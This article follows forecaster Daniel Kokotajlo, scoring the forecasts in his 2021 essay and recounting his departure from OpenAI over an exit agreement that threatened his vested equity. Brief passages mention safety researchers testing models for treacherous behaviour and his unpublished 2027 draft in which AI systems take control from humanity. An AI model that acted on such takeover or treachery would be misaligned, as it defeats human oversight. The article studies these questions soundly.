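# How the AI Futures Project began: Daniel Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI and the founding of a forecasting nonprofit

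## The 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" and how its forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that writes detailed scenarios of how advanced artificial intelligence may develop. Most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, and from one major individual donor. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, started it in 2024, a few months after he resigned from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He refused to sign an exit agreement when he left, which put equity he had already earned at risk. The New York Times and other papers covered the dispute. But Kokotajlo already had a reputation among people who follow AI forecasting, largely because of an August 2021 blog post in which he described the next five years of AI year by year.

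He had come to AI from philosophy, in which he earned a bachelor's degree at Notre Dame in 2014 and a master's at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2017. He stayed at Chapel Hill as a doctoral student. In his LessWrong biography, Kokotajlo writes that he left to work at AI Impacts, moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, and then went to OpenAI, which hired him in 2022. AI Impacts (2021) says it aims to answer questions about the future of AI that bear on decisions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo was working when he wrote the essay, studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a very large scale.

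Both groups care about the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters call their estimates of that date timelines, and usually give a median, the date by which they think AGI has an even chance of existing. Kokotajlo's median became much earlier in the years before the essay, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which implies a median of perhaps 2070. By early 2020 he had raised that chance to 40%, which implies a median near 2050. In November 2020 he put about 50% on a "point of no return" by 2030. The direction of the shift is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because the first two medians are inferred from his probabilities for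 2040, and a point of no return is not quite the same as AGI.

### The method and the case for stories

The essay began at a workshop. In June 2021, Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* (2021) invited people to spend two days writing plausible future histories of the world, criticising the implausible parts of each other's work, then revising and repeating the process. He posted his own contribution, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), on LessWrong on 6 August.

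Kokotajlo first wrote a history of 2022. He then treated that history as having happened, asked what 2023 would most plausibly bring, and continued this way year by year up to 2026. The result is a scenario forecast, a dated, concrete story that gives his best guess at each step. He wrote in *What 2026 looks like* that he knew of no other trajectory that was similarly detailed and clearly more plausible to him. He also wrote that he had to make a lot up, that several steps seemed implausible to him but he could think of nothing better, and that he fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

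Kokotajlo gave several reasons for writing the essay. By writing out a concrete case, a writer sometimes learns that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. Most serious discussion of the future of AI relied on abstractions such as "fast" or "slow" takeoff, with few worked examples. Most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold from past to future. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a year-by-year trajectory with actual GDP figures because he could not produce a consistent one himself. AI Impacts had announced the workshop on its blog and was collecting such stories. One aim of its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) was to check whether abstract views about the future have any plausible concrete version.

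The obvious objection to forecasting with a story is that each added event can never raise the probability of the whole, and usually lowers it. If a story contains thirty-five events and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story comes true about one time in forty. In Clara Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), an interview for Asterisk magazine, Kokotajlo agreed that a fully worked-out story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. He encourages everybody to do ordinary probability forecasting, and regards scenarios as "a complement to it rather than a substitute". A scenario can expose a plot hole that the author cannot fix, show that a possibility which sounded crazy consists of steps that each make sense, or raise questions that nobody had asked. His example of such a question is how chatbots would come to talk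 about their own feelings, which he says he only thought about because the story had reached that point.

This seems to us a good answer as far as the writer's own thinking goes, but it helps the reader less. A story gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell which sentences the author would bet on and which he added to fill out a year. It is also hard to score. On one of his weaker forecasts, about chip factories, Kokotajlo told Collier that his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge properly. Forecasters who do give numbers have also struggled with AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated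 it.

### The forecasts, year by year

The chapter for 2022 describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as obsolete. In it, the large companies have trained models on images and video as well as text, and have tuned some into chatbots that people enjoy and intellectuals consider shallow. The chatbot forecast was good, if slightly early. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about sixteen months after the essay appeared. In the comments under the essay, Kokotajlo admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones the public could use.

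For 2023 he predicted that the biggest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, that revenue would cover those costs "within a year or so", and that the hype would be "insane". Few people were forecasting such costs and revenue in 2021. Collier counts both forecasts as correct because training costs passed $100 million and OpenAI's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023.

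The 2024 chapter is more mixed. It describes a "full-on chip battle" between China and the United States, with export controls and tariffs. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later worked on *AI 2027*, noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the controls came earlier, in late 2022. Kokotajlo also expected the chip shortage to ease as the industry built many new factories. Collier points out that nearly all the planned factories ran late and that the shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory. She suggested that people with short timelines tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that he had not forecast robots everywhere and had been too cautious about how fast people would take up AI. He had written that hundreds of millions would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

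Two of Kokotajlo's technical ideas have since become standard under other names. A language model produces each word in something like a snap judgment, and he imagined models writing "notes to self" so that they could work through a problem in stages. Researchers now call this chain of thought. In the story it works badly in 2024, because the models get distracted and drift into gibberish. The second idea was "bureaucracies", now called agent frameworks or scaffolding, in which several copies of a model divide up a task, with one calling on another and a third reviewing the work. In the 2025 chapter, the excitement has shifted from making models bigger to running them longer, in bureaucracies, before they answer, which is a fair description of what AI companies were doing that year. When Collier asked how he had managed it, Kokotajlo said he had kept asking what the obvious next step was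 with the technology already available, and that he got "kind of lucky" with the exact years.

Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray them. Meta's program Cicero played well against people in late 2022, three years ahead of the story. Kokotajlo adds the caveat, from memory, that Cicero's developers hid from the other players that it was an AI, because in their tests people who knew could talk it into giving up its resources. The game's role in the story matters more than the date. He supposed that developers would turn chatbots into agents, systems that can act on a computer for long stretches, by training them on games. Agents did arrive in 2025, as he forecast, but developers built them by training models on mathematics, coding and web research problems.

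In the same chapter, safety researchers set traps to see whether a model will do something treacherous when it seems advantageous, and then argue over confusing results. Collier remarks that this "certainly happened a lot in 2025". The essay also made a smaller forecast, that a popular LessWrong post would turn out to be mostly AI-written, but neither of them could recall this happening.

The 2026 chapter opens with "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", which is probably the forecast that has aged best. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were reporting in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Kokotajlo had also imagined assistants that would play video games with their users. They mostly do not, and he now thinks he could have foreseen this with some simple arithmetic, because processing video with a model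 is very expensive and the feature would bring in little extra revenue.

He is less sure about his passage on "chatbot class consciousness". In it he supposed that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings, that users would find this boring, and that competition would push companies towards chatbots with more interesting things to say about themselves. Companies did start with the denials, as he expected, and have since tried other approaches. But Collier objected that Anthropic, which has gone furthest in giving its model Claude a character, seems to have acted more from conviction than for the market. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

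The essay's large failure is its forecast about propaganda. From 2024 on, AI systems in the story test messages on people and learn which ones shift their opinions. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and persuasion. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email client and payment processor. (The 2024 chapter also mentions "Harris' election" in passing, but Kamala Harris lost that year.) Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this", though he added that the effect could be larger than it looks, since the people who run bot farms do not publish their results. He has also pointed to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and to Donald Trump's Truth Social as signs of a split. We do not think these signs make the forecast correct, because AI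 causes the split in the story, as Collier pointed out, and Kokotajlo granted that the real one "didn't need the technological push".

### How others scored it

In a post announcing *AI 2027*, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. Alexander was a volunteer on the project, so his praise is not independent, and he also put the essay two years before ChatGPT when the gap was sixteen months. The only systematic grading is *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, a LessWrong post from February 2025. It lists everything in the chapters for 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably count as a prediction, 35 in all, and scores each for correctness and difficulty. Correctness is scored 0 (clearly wrong), 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) or 2 (clearly right), and difficulty runs from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on).

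| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Total | Mean correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Sum of the rows | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

We calculated the last row and the last column ourselves. The published total row lists 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong, which does not match the sums of the yearly rows. The published mean correctness is 1.43, but the yearly rows give 47 points over 35 predictions, or 1.34. The faulty total row does not produce 1.43 either. The grader changed several scores after receiving comments, so the figures may come from different versions. Whichever mean is right, a little over half of the predictions were clearly correct, and accuracy fell with each year, as one would expect.

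We would not rely on the numbers much more than that. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring and went mostly by intuition, with an occasional quick search. Eli Lifland commented on the first set of scores, which led to some of the changes, but he did not check every prediction carefully and does not endorse all the scores. He was also not an outsider, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, published in April 2025.

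Deciding what counted as a prediction took judgment; the grader included "The hype is building", for example. When the grader had OpenAI's o3-mini model extract predictions from the same text, it found two valid ones that the grader had missed. The model's correctness scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 points on a scale spanning two points, though the model could not search the web.

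Individual scores are open to dispute too. The grader listed the prediction about 2024's models, "We don't see anything substantially bigger", among the most impressive. Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year. The grader's list also included the prediction that the largest training run would use about 5×10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The grader first compared this with a model that had used less than a tenth of that amount, and a commenter then suggested xAI's Grok-2, at 3×10^25. Grok-2's figure is close, but it doesn't settle the forecast, which was about the largest run of the year. The grader also marked down the forecast that hype would fade in 2024, but a commenter thought that forecast was "completely on the money".

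*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* compares Kokotajlo with Isaac Asimov, whose predictions the research group Arb had scored on the same scales. Asimov averaged 0.82 for correctness. For "smartness", which is correctness multiplied by difficulty, Asimov averaged 2.50 and Kokotajlo 3.37. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as the grader acknowledges, because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most a little over three in the chapters scored. Different people also scored the two sets of predictions.

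Dividing the average smartness score by the average correctness score gives the typical difficulty of the predictions that earned credit. For Kokotajlo that is about 2.4, between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend", and for Asimov it is about 3. This fits Kokotajlo's own account that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that the essay seemed about right. On this reading, his achievement was to take seriously what a small group of insiders already expected and work out what it implied, when few others were doing so. The grader also had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had erred towards caution on AI capabilities.

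In 2026, Kokotajlo thought reality had stayed closer to the story than even he had expected. When Collier asked how much this should raise her confidence in his later forecasts, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either". The essay covers the progression from models that predict text to chatbots, then chain of thought, then agents. *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead but predicts more changes of that size, including AI that speeds up its own development, and he expects that forecast to be harder to get right.

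### The missing 2027 chapter

Kokotajlo wrote in the essay that he was posting 2022 to 2026 first so that feedback could help him with 2027 and later years. He said he would keep writing until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but he published no further chapters.

In December 2022, by then at OpenAI, he explained in a note under the essay why he had stopped at 2026. He had an unfinished draft of 2027 in which AI systems take control from humanity, an ending he had not planned but where the trends seemed to lead. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, wanted to get the earlier years online, and never returned to the draft. The story would probably have reached the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology driven by AI, in about 2028 or 2029. His median for AGI when he wrote the essay had been "something like 2029". Astral Codex Ten instead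 emphasizes that OpenAI limited how far he could speculate in public while he worked there. Both explanations could be true, but OpenAI's limits cannot explain why he left the draft unfinished in the months before it hired him.

He wanted this on the record because he thought many readers had missed it. He suspected that people who expected AGI in twenty years or more had found the story about right, without noticing that it gave AI abilities by 2026 that he considered strong evidence that something drastic was close. The draft is not public, so its contents are known only from his own account, which he gave sixteen months after the essay. That account does fit what he had written earlier. Nine months before the essay, he had put even odds on a point of no return by 2030, and he named extinction among the endings in the essay's first paragraph.

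## Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI and the exit agreement he refused

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and much of his work there was a private continuation of what he had done in the 2021 essay. AI Futures Project describes this work as scenario planning. According to a June 2024 New York Times report, the company asked him to forecast AI progress.

The job limited how far he could speculate in public, as Astral Codex Ten noted, though he was still posting notes under the essay in December 2022. He had also agreed on joining to keep the company's private information confidential. The exit papers that OpenAI gave departing staff in 2024 include "strategies", "policies" and "forecasts" among their examples of private information. If his own agreement used similar wording, he could have broken it by publishing a prediction he had made at work.

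### Why he left

By June 2024, two months after he resigned, Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, which meant OpenAI had perhaps three years to become much more careful. He also saw a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider release once it found out. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this when the article appeared, saying the tests had not used any OpenAI models.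 Kokotajlo's account of the approval was second-hand, so it is weaker evidence of what the board did than of why he lost trust.

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety", meaning it should spend more on guarding against AI's risks and less on racing to improve its models. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. The NZ Herald article includes no reply from Altman on this point.

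Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. In an email to his team, he wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he added, and he worried that the company was "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". He gave much the same reason on his LessWrong profile, which Gizmodo was quoting by May. In a public statement on 4 June, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #8* (2024), he said he had joined hoping that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but that it "never made this pivot".

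Kokotajlo's explanations are consistent. His complaint was mostly a forecast of how OpenAI would act when the stakes were higher, so it is hard to prove or refute from the events of 2024. He did not accuse the company in them of breaking the law or of having built a particular system that was already dangerous.

Kokotajlo was one of several safety staff to leave that year. William Saunders, a research engineer, had resigned in February. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI said he had leaked information, but Aschenbrenner says he was fired for sharing a memo on poor security with the board. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in mid-May. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* (2024) counts departures from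 November 2023 onwards. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that a group of about 30 people working on AGI safety had shrunk to about 16.

Their reasons differed. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is close to Kokotajlo's complaint. Fortune reported on 15 May 2024 that Sutskever had suggested he was leaving for a personal project and had expressed confidence in OpenAI's future. The exits therefore show that OpenAI was losing safety staff, but not that everyone who left agreed with Kokotajlo.

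### What employees owned

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees held these units through a company called Aestas. Business Insider reported a typical package of $300,000 in salary and about $500,000 a year in units.

Employees earn their units gradually. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the standard vesting schedule. Nothing vests until the first anniversary of the grant, when a quarter vests, and the rest vests in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Someone who received a grant on joining in 2022 and left in April 2024 would have vested roughly 30% to 56% of it, depending on the month they joined. OpenAI could agree different terms with individuals, and Kokotajlo's own grants are not public.

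Employees who leave a company normally lose their unvested equity but keep their vested equity, which people in the technology industry tend to regard as pay already received. When Kokotajlo first mentioned his loss on LessWrong, one commenter assumed he meant unvested equity, then added a correction after learning that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal".

Vested units were also hard to sell. Because OpenAI is a private company, employees could not sell them on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an organised opportunity for holders to sell. Under section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement, the holding company's manager, itself an OpenAI company, decides the timing and price of each tender offer, how many units people can sell and who may take part. Under section 7.8, Aestas can also buy out a former employee at any time for what it calls fair market value. A departing employee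 therefore had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even after securing the units.

### Two kinds of silence

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to accept a non-disparagement clause, which would have barred him from criticizing the company even if the criticism was true and based entirely on public facts. "I didn't take on any additional obligations when I left", he wrote in May 2024, in a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c. He remained under the confidentiality obligation he had accepted on joining, which stops him from revealing what he learned inside OpenAI but allows him to criticize the company based on public information. Confidentiality agreements still bound him when TIME profiled him that September.

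People in the same thread disagreed about how much the distinction matters in practice. One commenter had signed non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI at least three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and thought them perfectly reasonable, but said a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably disqualify someone from any role in which others might take their silence about a company as a good sign. Another replied that broad confidentiality agreements can have much the same effect, because people who are unsure what they can legally say tend to say almost nothing.

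### The exit papers

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's terms that month, and Vox later published several of the documents. The set discussed here contains a letter acknowledging a resignation and a contract headed "General Release". It is a standard form from 2024 with the employee's name and the dates removed, and nobody has shown that it is Kokotajlo's own copy. On the main points, the non-disparagement clause and the 60-day deadline, it matches his description of what OpenAI asked him to sign.

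In the letter, OpenAI tells the employee that units stop vesting on the last day of work. Anyone with vested units has 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose the units. But under section 24 of the contract, the offer lapses unless the employee signs within seven days. In a second report, Vox described how OpenAI pressed people to meet the shorter deadline. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days.

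In return, section 1 lets the employee keep the units that have already vested, but provides no severance payment or additional equity. Under section 2, the employee accepts this as full payment and agrees that keeping the units depends on the contract remaining in effect.

The employee gives up much more. Sections 5 and 6 contain the release, a promise not to sue OpenAI over anything that happened before signing. The employee waives a long list of claims, including wrongful termination, discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing, except where the law forbids waiving them.

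Section 10 requires the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The employee may tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but is liable if any of them tells anyone else. This clause helps explain why the public heard so little about the agreement before 2024, since people who had signed it could not easily warn colleagues what they would face on leaving.

Section 12 repeats and extends the duty of confidentiality, and section 14 adds the non-disparagement clause. The employee promises not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or its officers, directors, employees and investors, among others. The promise has no end date and no exception for true statements, and OpenAI makes no matching promise about the employee. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, summarised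 the clause as a lifelong ban on criticism. It is slightly narrower than that, because it covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". That limit would make little difference to someone who wanted to warn the public that the company was behaving irresponsibly.

Under Section 11, if the employee breaks these promises, OpenAI can seek damages and a court order, and if it proves a breach, it can recover its legal costs and the equity itself. An employee who signed could therefore still lose the units over a critical interview for as long as they held them, and the wording about recovering "any payments" could let OpenAI take back more than the units.

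The contract contains exceptions. Employees may file charges with government agencies and take part in their investigations, but may not collect any resulting money. The secrecy clause does not cover information about sexual harassment or abuse, unless the employee is the person accused. Employees keep rights they cannot legally waive, including the right under American labour law to act with colleagues over pay and working conditions. They may comply with court orders, but must promptly notify OpenAI's human resources department. A former researcher could therefore have taken a concern to a regulator, but none of the exceptions clearly covers a newspaper interview or a blog post about the risks of AGI.

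### Would the agreement have held up?

A contract normally requires each side to give something of value, which lawyers call consideration. If vested units already belonged to the employee, OpenAI gave nothing in return for the promises of silence, and a court could decline to enforce them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Her comment concerns normal company behavior and does not settle whether the contract was valid.

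Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI fired him just before his first equity vested, then offered him that equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed the exit papers. He says he refused. Mowshowitz thought this a terrible policy too, but noted that OpenAI was at least offering Aschenbrenner something in return, whereas Kokotajlo would have received only what he had already earned.

OpenAI's best answer is that the earlier agreements already required a release. A departing holder who does not sign a general release within 60 days loses every unit, vested or not, under both section 4 of the employee's grant agreements, which OpenAI relies on in its exit letter, and section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement. On this view, employees owned their vested units only on the condition that they would sign a release when they left, so keeping the units was something they gained by signing.

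This argument is reasonable for the release of claims but much weaker for the non-disparagement clause. In ordinary legal usage, signing a general release means giving up the right to sue over past events, and section 7.5(c) describes a release covering matters "up to and including" the time of departure, whereas a promise never to criticise the company concerns the future. OpenAI could point out that the same section requires a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". But an employee could reply that this lets OpenAI settle the wording of a release, not add whatever new duties it likes. Courts also generally expect a company to use such discretion in good faith.

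Even a successful argument about consideration would have helped people who had signed the exit agreement more than it helped Kokotajlo, because they could have used it to escape their promise of silence. He had made no such promise, and his problem was whether OpenAI could cancel his units under the earlier agreements. Someone in his position could have sent OpenAI a plain release of claims without the other terms and argued that this met the condition. OpenAI could then have rejected the release as unacceptable, and the dispute would have been about how much discretion that word gave the company.

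Labour law also offered some help. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects collective action by workers, ruled against severance agreements with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. But the ruling rests on the right to act collectively over working conditions, so it may not have covered an individual researcher's warnings about AGI. California also protects workers who disclose unlawful conduct at work, but the conduct Kokotajlo said worried him was mostly legal.

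The non-disparagement clause looks like the weakest part of the arrangement, and the requirement to sign some kind of release looks considerably stronger. Kokotajlo never had to test either in court because OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024, but employees deciding whether to sign could not count on OpenAI backing down. Under section 20, any dispute would go to private arbitration, where the loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees. Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. When one of them hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, which would have left him owning the units with no practical way to sell them.

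### What he gave up, and why

In a thread simeon_c started about raising money to compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that it was unclear how to value the equity, but that it was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least", and told people not to worry about his family. When another user asked whether that net worth included the equity, Kokotajlo confirmed that it did, and that his family had $15 left for every $85 he was giving up.

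He later told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. The encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* gives about $2 million, citing TIME's profile of him. The difference may only be rounding, or the larger figure may have begun as an estimate of the family's whole wealth, since $1.7 million is exactly 85% of $2 million. If the smaller figure is right, refusing to sign would have left the family with about $300,000. The equity figures are paper values, since he could sell his units only when OpenAI allowed it.

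In his June statement, Kokotajlo wrote that he and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak in future mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. By his account, the company accepted this and they parted ways. He was prepared to lose all his units when he refused, though he eventually kept them.

One LessWrong user asked whether the refusal had been worth it even on altruistic grounds, since Kokotajlo could have signed and given the money to good causes. Another thought it clearly was. He argued that a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should disqualify a person from leading an AI safety organisation, and especially from doing policy work, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of doing one or both.

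Kokotajlo was less sure. "Yeah idk whether the sacrifice was worth it", he wrote in May. He wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, but he did not yet know what he wanted to say, and he was "a bit scared of media attention".

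## OpenAI's reversal and the call for a right to warn

On Friday 17 May 2024, Piper described OpenAI's exit terms on Vox and gave Kokotajlo as the example of someone who had refused them. The company had not replied to her before publication, but a spokesperson later sent a statement that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company took this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

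### The week of 17 May 2024

Altman posted an apology on X the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never clawed any back, and that it would not take it from people who refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", but said he had not known about it and should have. In a message to employees that leaked to Vox, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

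By Kwon's account, then, some people at OpenAI knew of the problem from about mid-April, the month Kokotajlo resigned. His refusal to sign may have drawn their attention to it, although no published document shows this.

Vox published its second report on Wednesday 22 May, this time with many of the documents. Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took questions about the agreements at that day's regular staff meeting, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By the evening OpenAI had told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed. It said, "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now."

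In its message to former employees on Thursday 23 May, OpenAI said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). OpenAI also said it would not enforce any promises they had made not to recruit its employees.

The release's one stated exception was for cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The standard 2024 form contained no such promise, so people who had signed it were free to criticise the company. The exception must therefore have covered people who had negotiated their own terms. This is reasonable, since someone who bargained for OpenAI's silence may want to keep it. But people with enough leverage to negotiate are likely to have been senior, and outsiders cannot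 tell which of them are still bound. Bloomberg wrote that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. The release also left confidentiality obligations in place for everyone, including Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo gives OpenAI's staff much of the credit for the reversal. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that he had expected a small news story and some angry AI safety people, but had not expected employees to support him and make the company change its policies. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) gives some support for this. One employee who resigned in early June told colleagues on the company's Slack that the news had left him "shocked and angered", and asked Altman how he expected people to trust him with AGI when he had failed at the more basic task of not threatening departing staff. The threat to Kokotajlo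 also applied to every employee with units, since they would face the same papers when they left.

Patel said the threat was, in retrospect, an obvious bluff, and asked why nobody had called it earlier. Kokotajlo said that some friends had signed on their last day without reading past the first page. He thought others had probably reasoned that they could sign, criticise OpenAI anyway and trust it not to sue. He found that argument very powerful. He and his wife took legal advice but still did not know whether such terms were standard. The choice was easier for him because he expected a transformation by the end of the decade, after which extra money might matter little.

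### What the executives had signed

One of the two claims Altman made on 18 May, that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, has held up. None of the former employees in the Vox or CNBC reports said that the company had cancelled their units. But a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out, and Vox found that most of those who received this one gave in.

Altman's claim that he did not know is harder to accept. On 10 April 2023 he signed the incorporation documents for Aestas, the holding company, which include the 60-day deadline to sign a release or lose every unit. According to Vox, they also let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismisses to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". All three signatures on the signature page are Altman's. When Vox asked how these clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

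Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggest Altman did know. They show that he was formally responsible for the terms and had every opportunity to read them, but chief executives sign many long contracts drafted by lawyers, and his signature does not prove that he read this one closely. His use of "this" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the existence of the provision or to the way staff were using it against people who were leaving. The documents contradict the first reading more than the second, because the Aestas papers contain the power to cancel equity but no requirement to stay silent about the company.

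The evidence against Kwon is stronger. He had signed a termination letter that plainly required the employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement. It is hard to see how either man could have read the page he signed and missed the threat, though companies sometimes add executives' signatures to standard letters routinely.

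The emails that Vox obtained also show that OpenAI staff were actively applying the provision in the spring of 2024, with a seven-day deadline that left little time to find a lawyer. When one departing employee asked for two more weeks to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

### How a ban on selling works

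Altman's assurance covered cancellation but not exclusion from share sales, which OpenAI had also threatened. In the new papers it sent to the employee who had hired a lawyer, OpenAI warned that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

Such a ban would matter because there were few other ways to sell. By June 2024 OpenAI had held only three tender offers, in mid-2021, in the spring of 2023 and over the winter of 2023–24. A person whom OpenAI excluded would keep all their units and could still benefit if the company later went public or paid out profits. Until then, they would have almost no lawful way to turn units that were valuable on paper into money. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could exclude someone and still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

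OpenAI's replies addressed the price of shares, but not the worry about who was eligible to sell and how much they could sell. It told Vox that former employees had historically been "eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work". In June it told CNBC that "all eligible" current and former employees had been offered the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving. In at least two of the tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million and former employees only $2 million, usually months later. People who had joined competitors had to sell outside the official tender. OpenAI said this was because the law required it to share certain information with every seller in a tender, which could have included unannounced dealings with Microsoft.

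Former staff also worried about the clause that let Aestas buy them out at "fair market value". Each time they received units, they had filed a tax document giving the grant's fair market value as $0, and some asked whether OpenAI could now take the units for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. It would have had trouble defending that price, because investors had recently bought employees' units at a valuation of $86 billion, but a former employee would have had to pay to dispute it. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball", but added that many private companies keep similar discretion over resales.

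Later in June OpenAI gave way on most of this. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes a new policy under which current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and former staff at competitors would be included in the official tender. OpenAI also promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value and to revise its documents accordingly. It still fills current staff's orders first if holders want to sell more than investors have agreed to buy.

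That summer, US senators asked whether OpenAI would remove any other provisions it could use to penalise employees who spoke publicly, such as by excluding them from tender offers. The company replied that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not, which did not answer the question. The June policy was a real change, but former staff still depended on OpenAI to follow it.

### What happened to Kokotajlo's equity

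Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept his units. The release from non-disparagement did not affect him, because he had never signed that promise. He benefited instead from OpenAI's assurance that it would not cancel units even if the holder had refused to sign.

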